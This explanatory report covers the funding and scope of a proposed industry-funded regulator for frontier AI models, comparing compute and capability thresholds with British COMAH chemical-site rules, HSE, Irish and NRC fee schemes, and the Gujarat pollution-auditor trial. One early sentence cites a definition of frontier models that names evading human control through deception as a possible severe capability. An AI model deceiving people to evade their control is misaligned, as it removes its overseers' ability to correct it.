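# Industry-funded AI safety regulators and the classification of frontier models by capability

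## What is an industry-funded safety regulator, and why does it matter which models it covers?

A safety regulator is a body that writes rules for a dangerous activity, inspects the firms engaged in it, and can order a firm to stop. An industry-funded regulator gets most or all of its money from those firms instead of from taxpayers. Such regulators already exist for chemical works, power grids and stockbrokers, and in 2026 several AI companies and the US administration considered one for the most capable AI models. Anyone designing a regulator for AI has to decide where its money comes from and which models it covers, and each decision affects the other.

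The ordinary work of a regulator carries over to AI with some changes. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed safety standards for developers, the companies that train a model and decide on its release. They also proposed registration and reporting duties, so that a regulator knows what developers are building, and enforcement that could range from penalties to requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model. Reporting probably matters more for AI than for factories, because an inspector can see a storage tank from the road, but a developer can train a model in a data centre without anyone outside the company knowing what the model can do.

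### Four ways to pay for a regulator

The most familiar way to fund a regulator is general taxation. A legislature sets the regulator's budget, and an inspected firm contributes only its ordinary taxes. The regulator does not depend on any one firm's money, but its budget competes with other public spending and can shrink for reasons unrelated to the danger it regulates.

A service fee is a charge to one firm for work the regulator does on that firm, often by the hour. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, recovers the cost of certain inspections and investigations this way, and also charges for licences and approvals. Regulations give HSE the power to charge, and either set the fee or cap it at the costs HSE reasonably incurred. The cap follows the principle of cost recovery, which is that a regulator's charges should cover the cost of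 its work and no more. HSE makes no profit from an extra inspection, but its income still rises with the amount of inspecting it does.

A levy is a regular charge that all regulated firms owe, set by a formula, whether or not the regulator inspected them that year. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests a variant for AI that charges a percentage of spending on computing power. The companies that provide the computing power would pay it and pass the cost on to all their customers, and a statute would set upper and lower limits on the percentage. Thomas charges the providers instead of the developers to reduce the leverage that any single developer has over the regulator's budget.

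A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that writes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, usually under a government agency that can reject or change those rules. The main example in the AI debate is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, FINRA and its predecessors relied on people from the industry to develop rules, inspect firms, investigate suspected violations and discipline or expel members, while the SEC reviewed the rules and kept authority over consequential decisions. Membership is mandatory, so a firm cannot escape the rules by resigning. The rules have the force of law, and a member that loses a dispute can appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. Congress has also used self-regulatory organisations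 for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing.

The industry does not govern alone, so the name can be misleading. FINRA's board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who are not allowed to have a material business relationship with a member firm.

An industry can fund its regulator without controlling it. HSE charges the firms it inspects, but it remains a government agency, and paying the fee gives firms no vote on its rules. Thomas, who favours a self-regulatory organisation for AI, concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including industry funding and freedom from civil-service pay scales. He objects on practical grounds that Congress has never combined those features in a direct regulator, but has repeatedly done so in self-regulatory organisations. His own design is a hybrid, a self-regulatory organisation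 funded by a levy.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that could cause harm, however likely the harm is. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from that hazard, given the safeguards in place. The European Food Safety Authority's explainer *Hazard vs. risk* uses the example of a poisonous mushroom. The mushroom growing in the woods is a hazard, and eating it is a risk. A fence around the mushroom makes it much less likely that anyone eats it, but the mushroom is still as poisonous. *Hazard and Risk*, guidance from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, makes the same point about physical barriers in general, which minimise the risk but don't remove the hazard.

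Two AI models can pose the same hazard but very different risks. Suppose two developers each have a model that can break into a company's network. One runs the model on its own servers and blocks dangerous requests. The other publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run it without a filter.

A high-hazard classification places a site or model in the group with the strictest duties. A regulator could classify by hazard alone and examine the safeguards afterwards, or it could place a model with good safeguards in a class with lighter duties. This choice affects whether the regulator has to test the model with or without its filters.

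### Frontier models and the lines around them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though laws and proposals define the term differently. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception.

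Anderljung and colleagues chose the word "could" deliberately, because many of the duties they propose apply before anyone knows whether a model has a dangerous ability. Their definition leaves out some dangerous systems. Researchers once set a narrow drug-discovery system to look for maximally toxic molecules, and it identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. That system was not a foundation model, so Anderljung and colleagues would leave it to more targeted rules.

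A regulator cannot determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, so it needs something easier to observe. A common candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Thomas would set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP for now, and says that only a handful of models on the market exceeded it in July 2026. One chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 such chips would take a little under four months.

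A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but compute is only a proxy for danger. Anderljung and colleagues, who suggested compute as an initial filter, warned that developers can also reach state-of-the-art performance through high-quality data and new algorithmic ideas.

A capability threshold is a stated ability, such as completing a network attack unaided, above which a rule applies. Checking whether a model has reached it requires a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do. For a network attack, the tester might build a simulated company network, give the model a goal and record how far it gets. The result depends on elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. A model that fails with a bare prompt may succeed with better tools,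 so a weak test can place a dangerous model below the threshold. A capability threshold tracks danger more closely than a compute threshold does, but applying it requires an existing model, skilled testers and a lot of computing power, all of which someone must pay for.

### The boundary and the bill

When taxpayers fund a regulator, the definition of a high-hazard model determines which developers the regulator inspects. When the industry funds it, the definition usually also determines who pays, and in a self-regulatory organisation it can determine who votes on the rules.

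| Way of paying | What sets the amount | What a developer takes on when its model crosses the line |
|---|---|---|
| General taxation | The legislature's budget vote | Inspection |
| Service fee | The work the regulator does on that developer | Inspection, and a bill for it |
| Levy | A formula | Inspection, and a share of the regulator's costs even in a quiet year |
| Self-regulatory organisation | The body's own budget, usually with the supervisor's approval | Inspection, a share of the costs and a vote |

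A hypothetical self-regulatory organisation costs $100 million a year, splits the cost equally among its members and gives each one vote. If its capability threshold covers five developers, each pays $20 million and holds a fifth of the votes. If a lower threshold covers 20 developers, each pays $5 million and holds a twentieth. In practice, the total cost would also rise because there would be more models to test. A large developer might favour the lower threshold to spread the cost and put compliance work on smaller rivals, or the higher one to keep control of the rules among a few firms. A company just below the threshold avoids inspection and fees but has no say in rules that may apply to its next model.

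Thomas expects established firms to want the boundary wherever it suits them. He would therefore have the supervisor set the threshold and leave the self-regulatory organisation an advisory role, with a power to designate individual companies that have plainly structured themselves to avoid coverage. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes a different proposal from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, in which the industry-funded body would itself develop the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier.

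The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, who accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Thomas wants the regulator to cover start-ups that develop new models so that someone represents their interests, and he argues that the costs of taking part are small compared with the cost of frontier-scale computing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) is less optimistic, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complex certification process demands, and start-ups and open-source developers mostly do not. Both views may be right, since a start-up that can afford a frontier-scale training run can probably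 afford the membership, while a small group that adapts somebody else's model might not be able to.

An industry-funded regulator doesn't have to cover, charge and give votes to the same companies. In Thomas's scheme, foreign developers would have to meet the rules without a vote or a board seat, and companies that deploy open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would answer directly to the supervisor. The group that pays would be the largest, because the levy on computing power would fall on everyone who uses American data centres, including customers who have never trained a model.

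### The dispute over industry money

Industry funding follows the principle HSE gives for its own charges, that those who create a risk should pay for its regulation. There is also a practical argument, that public budgets may not reliably cover the staff and testing a regulator needs. Thomas uses roughly $1 million a year as a benchmark for the pay of a good AI engineer and does not trust "unstable congressional appropriations" to cover such costs. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, likewise expects that most of the money for staff and large-scale testing would have to come from industry. However, firms that fund a regulator may gain influence over it, which raises the risk of capture, where a regulator drifts towards serving the firms it regulates instead of the public. Kahn notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly criticised FINRA for favouring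 the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Her criticism does not establish that the funding is the cause, since a tax-funded agency can also drift towards an industry it relies on for information. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

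These questions became practical in June 2026, when US export controls led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily and OpenAI changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies objected. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the administration then considered an independent regulator under the SEC, though it was unclear who would fund it. That effort had stalled by late September. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays an unconfirmed report that the three companies planned to set up their own body, without government oversight, by early 2027. The administration had meanwhile turned to a voluntary accord with AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed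 to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

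## How do regulators of industrial hazards choose their sites and charge them?

Regulators of chemical plants have used high-hazard classification for decades, and their rules determine which sites they inspect and what each site pays. Britain's *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) cover both. They implement the EU's Seveso III Directive, named after the Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. According to HSE's overview for operators, *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, the regulations implement all of the directive except its land-use rules, which Britain put into planning law.

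COMAH applies to whole sites, and the firm in control of a site is its operator. A "competent authority" enforces the rules. In England this is HSE and the Environment Agency acting jointly, except at nuclear sites, where the Office for Nuclear Regulation replaces HSE.

### A list with two quantities

Schedule 1 of the COMAH Regulations is a list of dangerous substances with quantities in tonnes. One part names 48 substances or groups of substances. The other part covers everything else by category, such as flammable gases or substances that are acutely toxic. Most entries have a lower and an upper quantity. A site that holds at least the lower quantity is a lower-tier site, and one that holds at least the upper quantity is an upper-tier site with stricter duties. These are some of the quantities as ministers set them in 2015:

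| Entry | Lower quantity (t) | Upper quantity (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Petroleum products | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Oxygen | 200 | 2,000 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Flammable gases (category) | 10 | 50 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Hydrogen | 5 | 50 |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Methyl isocyanate | none | 0.15 |

Where a substance has its own entry, that entry overrides the category, which can make the rule stricter or looser. Hydrogen is a flammable gas, but its lower quantity is 5 t instead of the category's 10 t. Oxygen is an oxidising gas, but its quantities are 200 t and 2,000 t instead of the category's 50 t and 200 t. Methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, has no lower quantity, so a site with 150 kg of it is in the upper tier.

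The operator has to count the largest amount of each substance likely to be on the site at any one time, so a tank that is usually half empty counts as full if the operator sometimes fills it. The operator also has to count substances that a process could foreseeably generate if it went out of control. At Seveso, for example, dioxin formed when a reaction overheated, although the plant did not make it as a product.

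COMAH classifies sites by hazard and deals with safeguards later. Ten tonnes of chlorine count the same in a new tank with excellent valves as in a rusty one. As a narrow exception, an operator can ignore a substance for classification if the site has no more than 2% of the qualifying quantity (200 kg for chlorine in the lower tier) and keeps it where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

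### Adding substances together

With quantities alone, an operator could hold several dangerous substances, keep each one just below its limit and stay outside the Regulations. An aggregation rule prevents this. The operator divides the amount of each substance by its qualifying quantity and adds the fractions:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + …

Here q is the amount on the site and Q is the quantity in the Schedule. A site is at least lower tier if the total is 1 or more using the lower quantities, and upper tier if the total is 1 or more using the upper quantities.

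Suppose a site has 6 t of chlorine and 25 t of anhydrous ammonia. Both amounts are below the lower quantities, which are 10 t for chlorine and 50 t for ammonia. But as fractions of those quantities they add up to 6/10 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so COMAH applies. As fractions of the upper quantities they add up to 6/25 + 25/200 = 0.24 + 0.125 = 0.365, which is less than 1, so the site is lower tier.

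The operator does this sum three times, once each for health, physical and environmental hazards, and a total of 1 in any of them is enough. Chlorine and ammonia are both toxic to inhale, so both go in the health sum. A toxic powder and a flammable liquid with no toxic properties would go in different sums, presumably because a small poisoning hazard and a small fire hazard do not add up to a large hazard of either kind.

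Under the aggregation rule, a small delivery can bring a site within COMAH. A site with 9 t of chlorine and nothing else is outside the Regulations. If it takes in 5 t of ammonia, a tenth of ammonia's lower quantity, its score rises from 0.9 to exactly 1 and the Regulations apply. The operator can leave their scope by storing less, which reduces the hazard. It could also move the ammonia to a second site some distance away, which reduces the hazard at the first site but leaves the total unchanged.

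An explosion at one site can damage tanks at a neighbouring site, so the authority has to identify "domino groups", clusters of COMAH sites where location or inventory could make a major accident more likely or worse. Operators in a group must exchange information and account for each other's hazards in their safety plans. They also have to warn neighbouring sites that are too small for COMAH. The threshold quantities still apply to each site separately, so two neighbouring lower-tier sites don't count as one upper-tier site.

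### What each tier has to do

Every operator has to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. HSE interprets this in proportion to the hazard, and expects operators to reduce risks to people to a level as low as reasonably practicable. Operators in both tiers also have to send the authority a notification, write a major accident prevention policy and run a safety management system to carry it out. HSE expects the policy to be short, with the details in the plant's operating procedures, training records and audits. Operators have to review the policy at least every five years.

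An upper-tier operator must also prepare a safety report. The report describes the site, its surroundings, its processes and its dangerous substances. It also sets out the major accidents that could happen, how probable they are or under what conditions they might occur, and what could trigger them. The operator must show in the report that it has taken the necessary measures to prevent those accidents and limit the damage. The authority then examines the report.

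The report works much like a licence application, although the COMAH Regulations don't call it one. An operator must receive the authority's conclusions on the report before it starts building a new upper-tier site, and again before it starts operating the site. The authority must prohibit operation if the safety measures are seriously deficient. The authority has no fixed deadline for examining the report, but must finish "within a reasonable period of time". Once the site is running, the operator must review the report at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident, before a significant modification, or when new facts or technical knowledge justify it.

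Upper-tier operators also write an internal emergency plan and test it at least every three years. The local authority writes a plan for the area outside the site, using information from the operator. People who might be affected by an accident must receive safety information without having to ask for it.

### The operator classifies its own site

Legislators set the list of dangerous substances and the qualifying quantities, the operator applies them to its own site, and the authority checks the result, so no HSE official has to judge whether a plant is a major hazard. The operator must notify the authority before construction and again before operation, giving the dangerous substances, their quantity and physical form, the activities on the site, and anything nearby that could cause an accident or make one worse. It must also notify the authority before significantly increasing or decreasing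 the quantity of a dangerous substance.

An operator might understate its stock to avoid the upper tier. The Regulations therefore require inspections whether or not the operator has sent in a report. Inspectors must check that the safety report matches conditions at the site. The authority can prohibit operation if the operator misses a notification deadline, and a serious breach of the Regulations can lead to an unlimited fine or up to two years in prison. The authority also publishes each site's name, address and hazard classification, so neighbours and competitors can check whether a site is listed.

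Because operators classify their own sites, the authority has little discretion over who is covered. Disputes about a site's tier are mostly about the tonnage and properties of its chemicals, which an inspector can check more easily than the abilities of an AI model. The authority has more discretion over how often it visits. It has to consider the possible effects on people and the environment, the operator's compliance record and the findings of environmental inspectors, so two sites in the same tier can receive quite different numbers of visits.

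### Changing the list after accidents

A published list covers only the accidents its writers anticipated, and European legislators have repeatedly changed the Seveso rules after accidents exposed gaps. They amended the first Seveso Directive, which dates from 1982, in 1987 and 1988, following the Bhopal disaster and a 1986 fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel, where firefighting water washed pesticides into the Rhine. The 1988 amendment extended the rules on storage, since a warehouse can cause a major accident without making any chemicals.

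Three more accidents followed. In January 2000 a mining-waste dam failed at Baia Mare in Romania and released water containing cyanide. In May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in the Dutch city of Enschede. In September 2001 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse. A 2003 amendment extended the rules to some mining-waste facilities, revised those for explosives and fireworks, and rewrote the entries for ammonium nitrate.

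The COMAH Regulations still reflect those accidents. They generally exempt mines and quarries, but they cover working waste ponds and dams that contain dangerous substances. Ammonium nitrate has four entries, with lower qualifying quantities that range from 5,000 t for certain compound fertilisers down to 10 t for material that fails its specification or a detonation test. The Toulouse warehouse held rejected material of this kind. A single quantity would either have missed a few dozen tonnes of the dangerous form or covered many ordinary fertiliser stores.

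The Regulations can also deal with some new dangers before another accident happens. Their categories cover substances that are not listed by name, and they follow the EU's general rules on classifying and labelling chemicals, so a substance can enter COMAH when its classification changes. Waste and other materials outside those general rules are provisionally assigned to the most similar entry if they could cause a similar major accident. A site that comes under COMAH because of a change in the rules, rather than in its stock, has a year to send its notification and write its policy, and an upper-tier site has two years to submit a safety report. These provisions help with an unfamiliar substance that behaves like a familiar one, but they probably would not have helped at Baia Mare, because the earlier rules excluded the activity itself.

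### What goes on the bill

Under COMAH, sites pay a service fee. According to HSE's *Competent Authority guidance on cost recovery for COMAH activities* (2025), each part of the authority records the hours its staff spend on a site and multiplies them by an hourly rate. There is no annual charge for being on the list, so a site that needs no work from the authority in a given year would owe nothing, though the inspection programme makes a long run of such years unlikely.

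The operator pays for the examination of its safety report, including time spent on any further information the authority asks for. It pays for inspections, including the inspector's preparation, the visit, the write-up and the review of the operator's response. It also pays for accident investigations, most enforcement work and the work of identifying domino groups. At an upper-tier site, the fee normally covers ordinary workplace safety too, such as an inspector's time on a forklift accident, unless the dangerous substance is incidental to the site's main business.

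Some work is free, and the exclusions affect how operators and inspectors behave:

- The authority does not charge for advice to a firm that has not yet come under COMAH, so a firm that is unsure of its position can ask. It does charge for work on a safety report before the operator formally submits it.
- Charging stops when a prosecution reaches court. In England and Wales this is when the authority obtains a summons. The operator pays for the gathering of evidence up to that point, but the authority cannot add its later prosecution work to the fee.
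- An operator that appeals to a tribunal against an enforcement notice does not pay for the authority's work on the appeal, and the same is true of the first three stages of the internal procedure for challenging a regulatory decision. Otherwise a firm with a good case might give up because the argument was adding to its bill.
- Time spent on a dispute over an invoice is also free.

HSE has charged £218 an hour for COMAH work since 1 April 2026 (HSE, 2026). The rate was £202 in April 2024 (HSE, *Cost recovery for COMAH Activities*) and £212 immediately before the latest increase (Forbes Solicitors, *HSE confirms increase to cost recovery rates across key regulatory regimes*, 2026). It is far higher than an inspector's pay because it also covers travel, management, scientific support and a share of HSE's spending on computers, buildings and administration. Since travel is included in the rate,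 the operator of a remote plant doesn't pay extra for it.

COMAH fees are subject to the usual cost-recovery cap, but the cap does little to keep the costs themselves down. The Environment Agency raised the hourly rate for its share of COMAH work from £161 to £264 in July 2025, an increase of 64%, and charges £274.03 until 31 March 2027. The agency's response to a consultation on this and other hourly charges, *Time and materials and medium combustion plant* (2025), attributes the increases to salaries, support costs, employers' national insurance, inflation since the last reviews and past deficits. Some respondents said that the agency should become more productive instead of charging more, and others wanted the government to pay. The agency replied that it makes no profit and that the environment ministry and the Treasury scrutinise its costs. HSE (2026) likewise set its new rates to recover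 its full costs, and a minister approved them. Operators cannot switch to a cheaper regulator in either case, so keeping costs down depends on outside scrutiny instead of competition.

An operator usually receives two invoices for a joint inspection, one from HSE and one from the environment agency. HSE's invoice shows who did the work and when, the hours spent on each activity, the rate and the total, with comments to support the charge. Payment is due within 30 days. An operator that disagrees with an invoice first discusses it informally with the authority and can then use a formal dispute procedure. Complaints about the charging system as a whole go to senior officials and, if they cannot settle the matter, to a review group. Industry representatives also meet the authority once a year to discuss how charging works. If an operator refuses to pay, the authority can recover the money only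 as a civil debt.

### The price of one safety report

HSE's *Charging for COMAH Activities* (2010) gives the hours inspectors spent on real cases. The table gives rough estimates based on those hours, multiplying HSE's by £218 and the agency's by £274.03.

| Site | HSE hours | Agency hours | Cost at 2026 rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrochemical warehouses, up to about 25 people | 142 | 45.6 | £43,500 |
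| Petrochemical plant, up to 287 people | 511 | 50 | £125,100 |
| Oil refinery, about 350 people | 996 | 90 | £241,800 |

The hours come from a guide to the older 1999 Regulations, so a current assessment could take more or less time. HSE also warned that the examples might not be typical and that the effort depends on the quality of the report and the condition of the site. Even so, the examples show how widely fees can vary. The refinery's assessment costs more than five times as much as the warehouses'. Its report had a core volume and nine more for individual installations, while the warehouses' report was a single volume. But the warehouses pay more per person on site, about £1,700 compared with about £700 at the refinery. An hourly fee rises with the complexity of the hazard, and small firms get no discount.

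The authority does not have to repeat a full assessment every year. The refinery's bill would come to about £48,000 a year if spread over the five years until the next compulsory review. The authority charges separately for inspections, but they cost much less. A follow-up inspection of the petrochemical plant took 50 hours in total, which would cost about £11,200 at current rates.

A site's tier is a poor guide to its inspection bill. Inspecting one lower-tier chemical works, with many processes at high temperature and pressure, took 132 hours, which would now cost about £30,100. Inspecting the upper-tier warehouses took just under 50 hours and would cost about £11,100. The warehouses held enough dangerous material for the upper tier, but inspectors had less to examine there.

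Charges vary most for accidents. HSE and the agency spent more than 1,200 hours investigating a serious refinery fire. Those hours would cost about £270,000 today, not counting the enforcement work. At another site, where two toxic releases could have killed someone, HSE spent only 16.5 hours, or about £3,600, mostly reviewing the company's own detailed investigation.

An hourly fee gives an operator good reason to write a clear report, keep its plant in order and investigate its own accidents thoroughly. It also discourages long conversations with inspectors, because each hour spent discussing a draft safety report costs the operator £218. The fee pays for as much of the regulator's time as a difficult site needs, but gives the regulator no strong financial reason to finish quickly. The next section takes up the empirical question of whether dependence on chargeable work affects what inspectors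 find.

### Charging only when something is wrong

HSE charges ordinary workplaces differently. Under Fee for Intervention, a business pays only if an inspector finds a material breach of health and safety law. Since April 2026, HSE has charged £188 an hour for the time it spends identifying the breach and helping the business fix it. Lower-tier COMAH sites can be charged under both systems, because HSE uses COMAH fees for work on major accident hazards and Fee for Intervention for breaches of other safety law. Fee for Intervention does not apply to licensed nuclear sites.

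The scheme's attraction is that careful firms pay nothing. The government introduced it to move the cost of regulation from taxpayers to businesses, and in practice the businesses that pay are those that inspectors catch breaking the rules. This rewards compliance more directly than COMAH does, because a well-run COMAH site still pays for its inspections.

The drawback is that someone else has to pay for every visit that finds nothing wrong. When the rate rose from £129 to £154, British Safety Council's *HSE increases Fee For Intervention (FFI) charges by almost 20 per cent* reported that the scheme had recently been costing HSE more than it recovered. If every business obeyed the law, the scheme would raise no money, but HSE would still have to inspect businesses to know they were complying. The charge also gives a business a financial reason to contest a finding of breach, and less reason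 to invite an inspector to look at something it is unsure about. And because an inspector who finds a material breach also triggers a bill, the finding can be harder to believe.

### A daily rate with a maximum

Ireland applies the same Seveso Directive but charges differently. Under its fee scale, *Charging for Services*, the Health and Safety Authority (HSA) has charged €600 per working day since January 2016. An operator submitting its first safety report pays €6,000 upfront for ten days of assessment, then the daily rate for any further days, up to a total of 40 days, or €24,000. The initial charge for a five-year update or a significant change is €3,000.

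The maximum is low compared with the British bills. Inspectors spent 1,086 hours on the British refinery's report, or about 145 working days of 7.5 hours. If Irish inspectors took as long over a similar report, the daily rate would bring the bill to about €87,000, and the cap would cut it by more than €60,000. The warehouses took about 25 days, so their operator would pay roughly €15,000, which is below the cap. The cap therefore helps the operators of the most complicated sites, while those of simpler sites still pay for every day.

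A firm planning a new plant in Ireland can budget for a fixed maximum fee, which it cannot do in Britain. But after day 40 the operator no longer saves money by making its report easier to assess, and the authority has to use other money or stop. A regulator short of staff might be tempted to stop. British fees may not exceed the cost of the work, whereas under the Irish Chemicals Acts fees may not be less than the cost. A fixed maximum is hard to reconcile with the Irish rule when an assessment overruns.

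HSA caps some of its charges, but not those for investigations, which it bills at the daily rate plus travel and subsistence for as long as they last. Leaving these charges uncapped is sensible because an operator can't then shorten an accident investigation by waiting for the regulator to run out of paid days.

### Hourly fees and annual fees together

Nuclear regulation in the United States combines service fees with a levy, charged as annual fees. The law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover approximately all of its annual budget from the firms it regulates, apart from activities that Congress or the Commission has excluded. In *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the NRC starts with a budget of $971.5 million and subtracts $152.6 million for excluded activities, which include relief for small entities and an exemption for non-profit educational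 institutions. After small billing adjustments, it has to collect $818.8 million. It expects $188.2 million from service fees, which cover work such as licensing and inspection that benefits an identifiable firm. Annual fees supply the other $630.6 million, about 77% of the total.

The annual fees pay for work that the NRC cannot fairly bill to one site, such as research and rule-making. For power reactors, the NRC takes the cost of regulating them, subtracts the service fees it expects to collect from them, makes some small adjustments and divides the rest equally among 95 reactors. The annual fee is $5.554 million per reactor, plus $325,000 for spent fuel storage and decommissioning. A reactor's safety record does not affect its annual fee, although hourly fees will probably be higher for a reactor with a poor record.

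The NRC charges fuel facilities according to their hazard and the effort of regulating them. It scores each type of facility on the safety and security work its processes require, and divides the annual cost in proportion to the scores. A plant that handles highly enriched uranium owes $5.827 million, and one that handles low-enriched uranium owes $1.975 million. The scores exclude inspections and other work that the NRC bills by the hour, so a facility does not pay for the same work twice.

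Combining service fees with annual fees gives the regulator a steady income even when there is little licensing to do, but it also makes each firm's bill depend on what the others pay. The NRC expected its service fees from power reactors to fall by $15.5 million in 2026, partly because staff had found ways to review licence renewals in fewer hours and partly because of a government shutdown. Annual fees make up the difference, so a fall of that size would by itself add about $163,000 to the annual fee for each reactor, which rose by $235,000 that year. A more efficient review saves the applicant money, but unless the NRC's budget shrinks too, other licensees pay more.

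Each firm's fee also depends on how many firms share the total. When the Palisades plant in Michigan returned to the operating group, the NRC spread the cost over 95 reactors instead of 94. Without Palisades, each of the others would have owed about $59,000 more on the same total. Fees rose for the NRC's remaining users of radioactive materials partly because Connecticut took over the regulation of its own licensees, which removed about 100 of them from the NRC's books.

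Cutting staff does not necessarily lower a regulator's hourly rate. The NRC's standard rate rose from $318 to $337 in 2026, even though the costs used to calculate it fell by 3.3%. The agency had lost the equivalent of about 121 full-time staff from its direct work, mainly through resignations, so it spread its support costs over fewer billable hours. Salaries for direct work make up less than half of the costs used to calculate the rate.

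Congress has reduced fees for firms it wants to encourage. Applicants with advanced reactor designs pay $154 an hour, which covers the reviewers' salaries and benefits but not support costs. The law excludes the resulting $19.4 million shortfall from fee recovery, so the NRC does not pass it on to other licensees. Congress has also set a ceiling on the annual fee for existing reactors, which should as far as practicable stay below the 2015 level adjusted for inflation. In 2026 that ceiling was $6.537 million, almost $1 million above the actual fee.

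The NRC's newest change resembles the Irish cap. From 17 August 2026 it limits the service fees for requested reviews that end in a final safety evaluation, following an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. The caps are meant to enforce fixed deadlines, which the order also calls for and the NRC plans to set in a later rule. An applicant gets a predictable price, and the NRC loses money on a slow review. But a review can be slow because the staff are inefficient or because the design has a problem that takes time to understand, and a cap penalises the regulator equally for both. Under the NRC's usual fee calculation, the unpaid hours would be added to other licensees' annual fees unless the law or the Commission excludes them.

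## Does payment by the inspected firm change what inspectors find?

A firm can pay for its own inspection without having any power over the result. A learner driver pays for a driving test, but does not choose the examiner and gets no refund after failing. A company, by contrast, can choose the auditor it pays and hire a different one the next year if it dislikes the report.

Arguments about industry funding often fail to separate three questions: who pays for the inspection, who chooses the inspector, and whether the firm can withhold money after a bad verdict. A client can withhold money by taking next year's contract elsewhere, an employer by holding back a promotion, and an industry by lobbying the legislature to cut a regulator's fees. A site regulated under the UK's Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) rules pays for its inspections but has no say in who inspects it, and a bad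 verdict only increases its bill.

| Arrangement | Does the firm bear the cost? | Does it choose the inspector? | Can it withhold money after a bad verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMAH inspections in Britain | Yes, by the hour | No | No |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat, India, before 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by changing auditor |
| The same audits since 2015 | Yes, a fixed fee | No | No |
| US reviews of new drugs | Yes, in part | No | Only as an industry, when Congress renews the fees |
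| Workplace safety inspections in California | No fee for the visit | No | No |
| US offshore drilling inspections before 2010 | Mostly no | No | No, but it could offer an inspector a job |
| Boeing staff who approved designs for the US government | Yes, as salary | Yes | Yes, as their employer |

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1995 farmers there went to court over factory waste in an irrigation canal, and the state's High Court responded by requiring polluting plants to get audits from private environmental auditors. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that nobody involved thought the system worked, including the plants and the auditors. It was published by 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes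 and supported this one. Hardik Shah, an official at the Gujarat Pollution Control Board who joined the research team, said the usual payment barely covered satisfactory measurement. An auditor who did the job properly could therefore lose both money on the audit and the client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the board on a replacement and published the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They moved 233 of them, chosen at random, to a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one. The trial ran for two years and made four changes:

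- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for real measurements.
- Technical staff from outside the audit firms revisited a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the re-checks.

Auditors working under the old system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent re-checks put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just under the legal limit, since an auditor who makes up a number to satisfy the board has no reason to make it much lower.

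Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants in the new system than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants responded to honest reports by polluting less, but this effect was smaller and less certain than the effect on the audits. J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, reports in its summary *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that air and water emissions fell by 28%, mostly at the plants that polluted most. The published paper gives the overall reduction as 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary between plants. It finds no statistically significant fall in air pollution alone, so the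 evidence for cleaner air is much weaker than the evidence for truthful audits.

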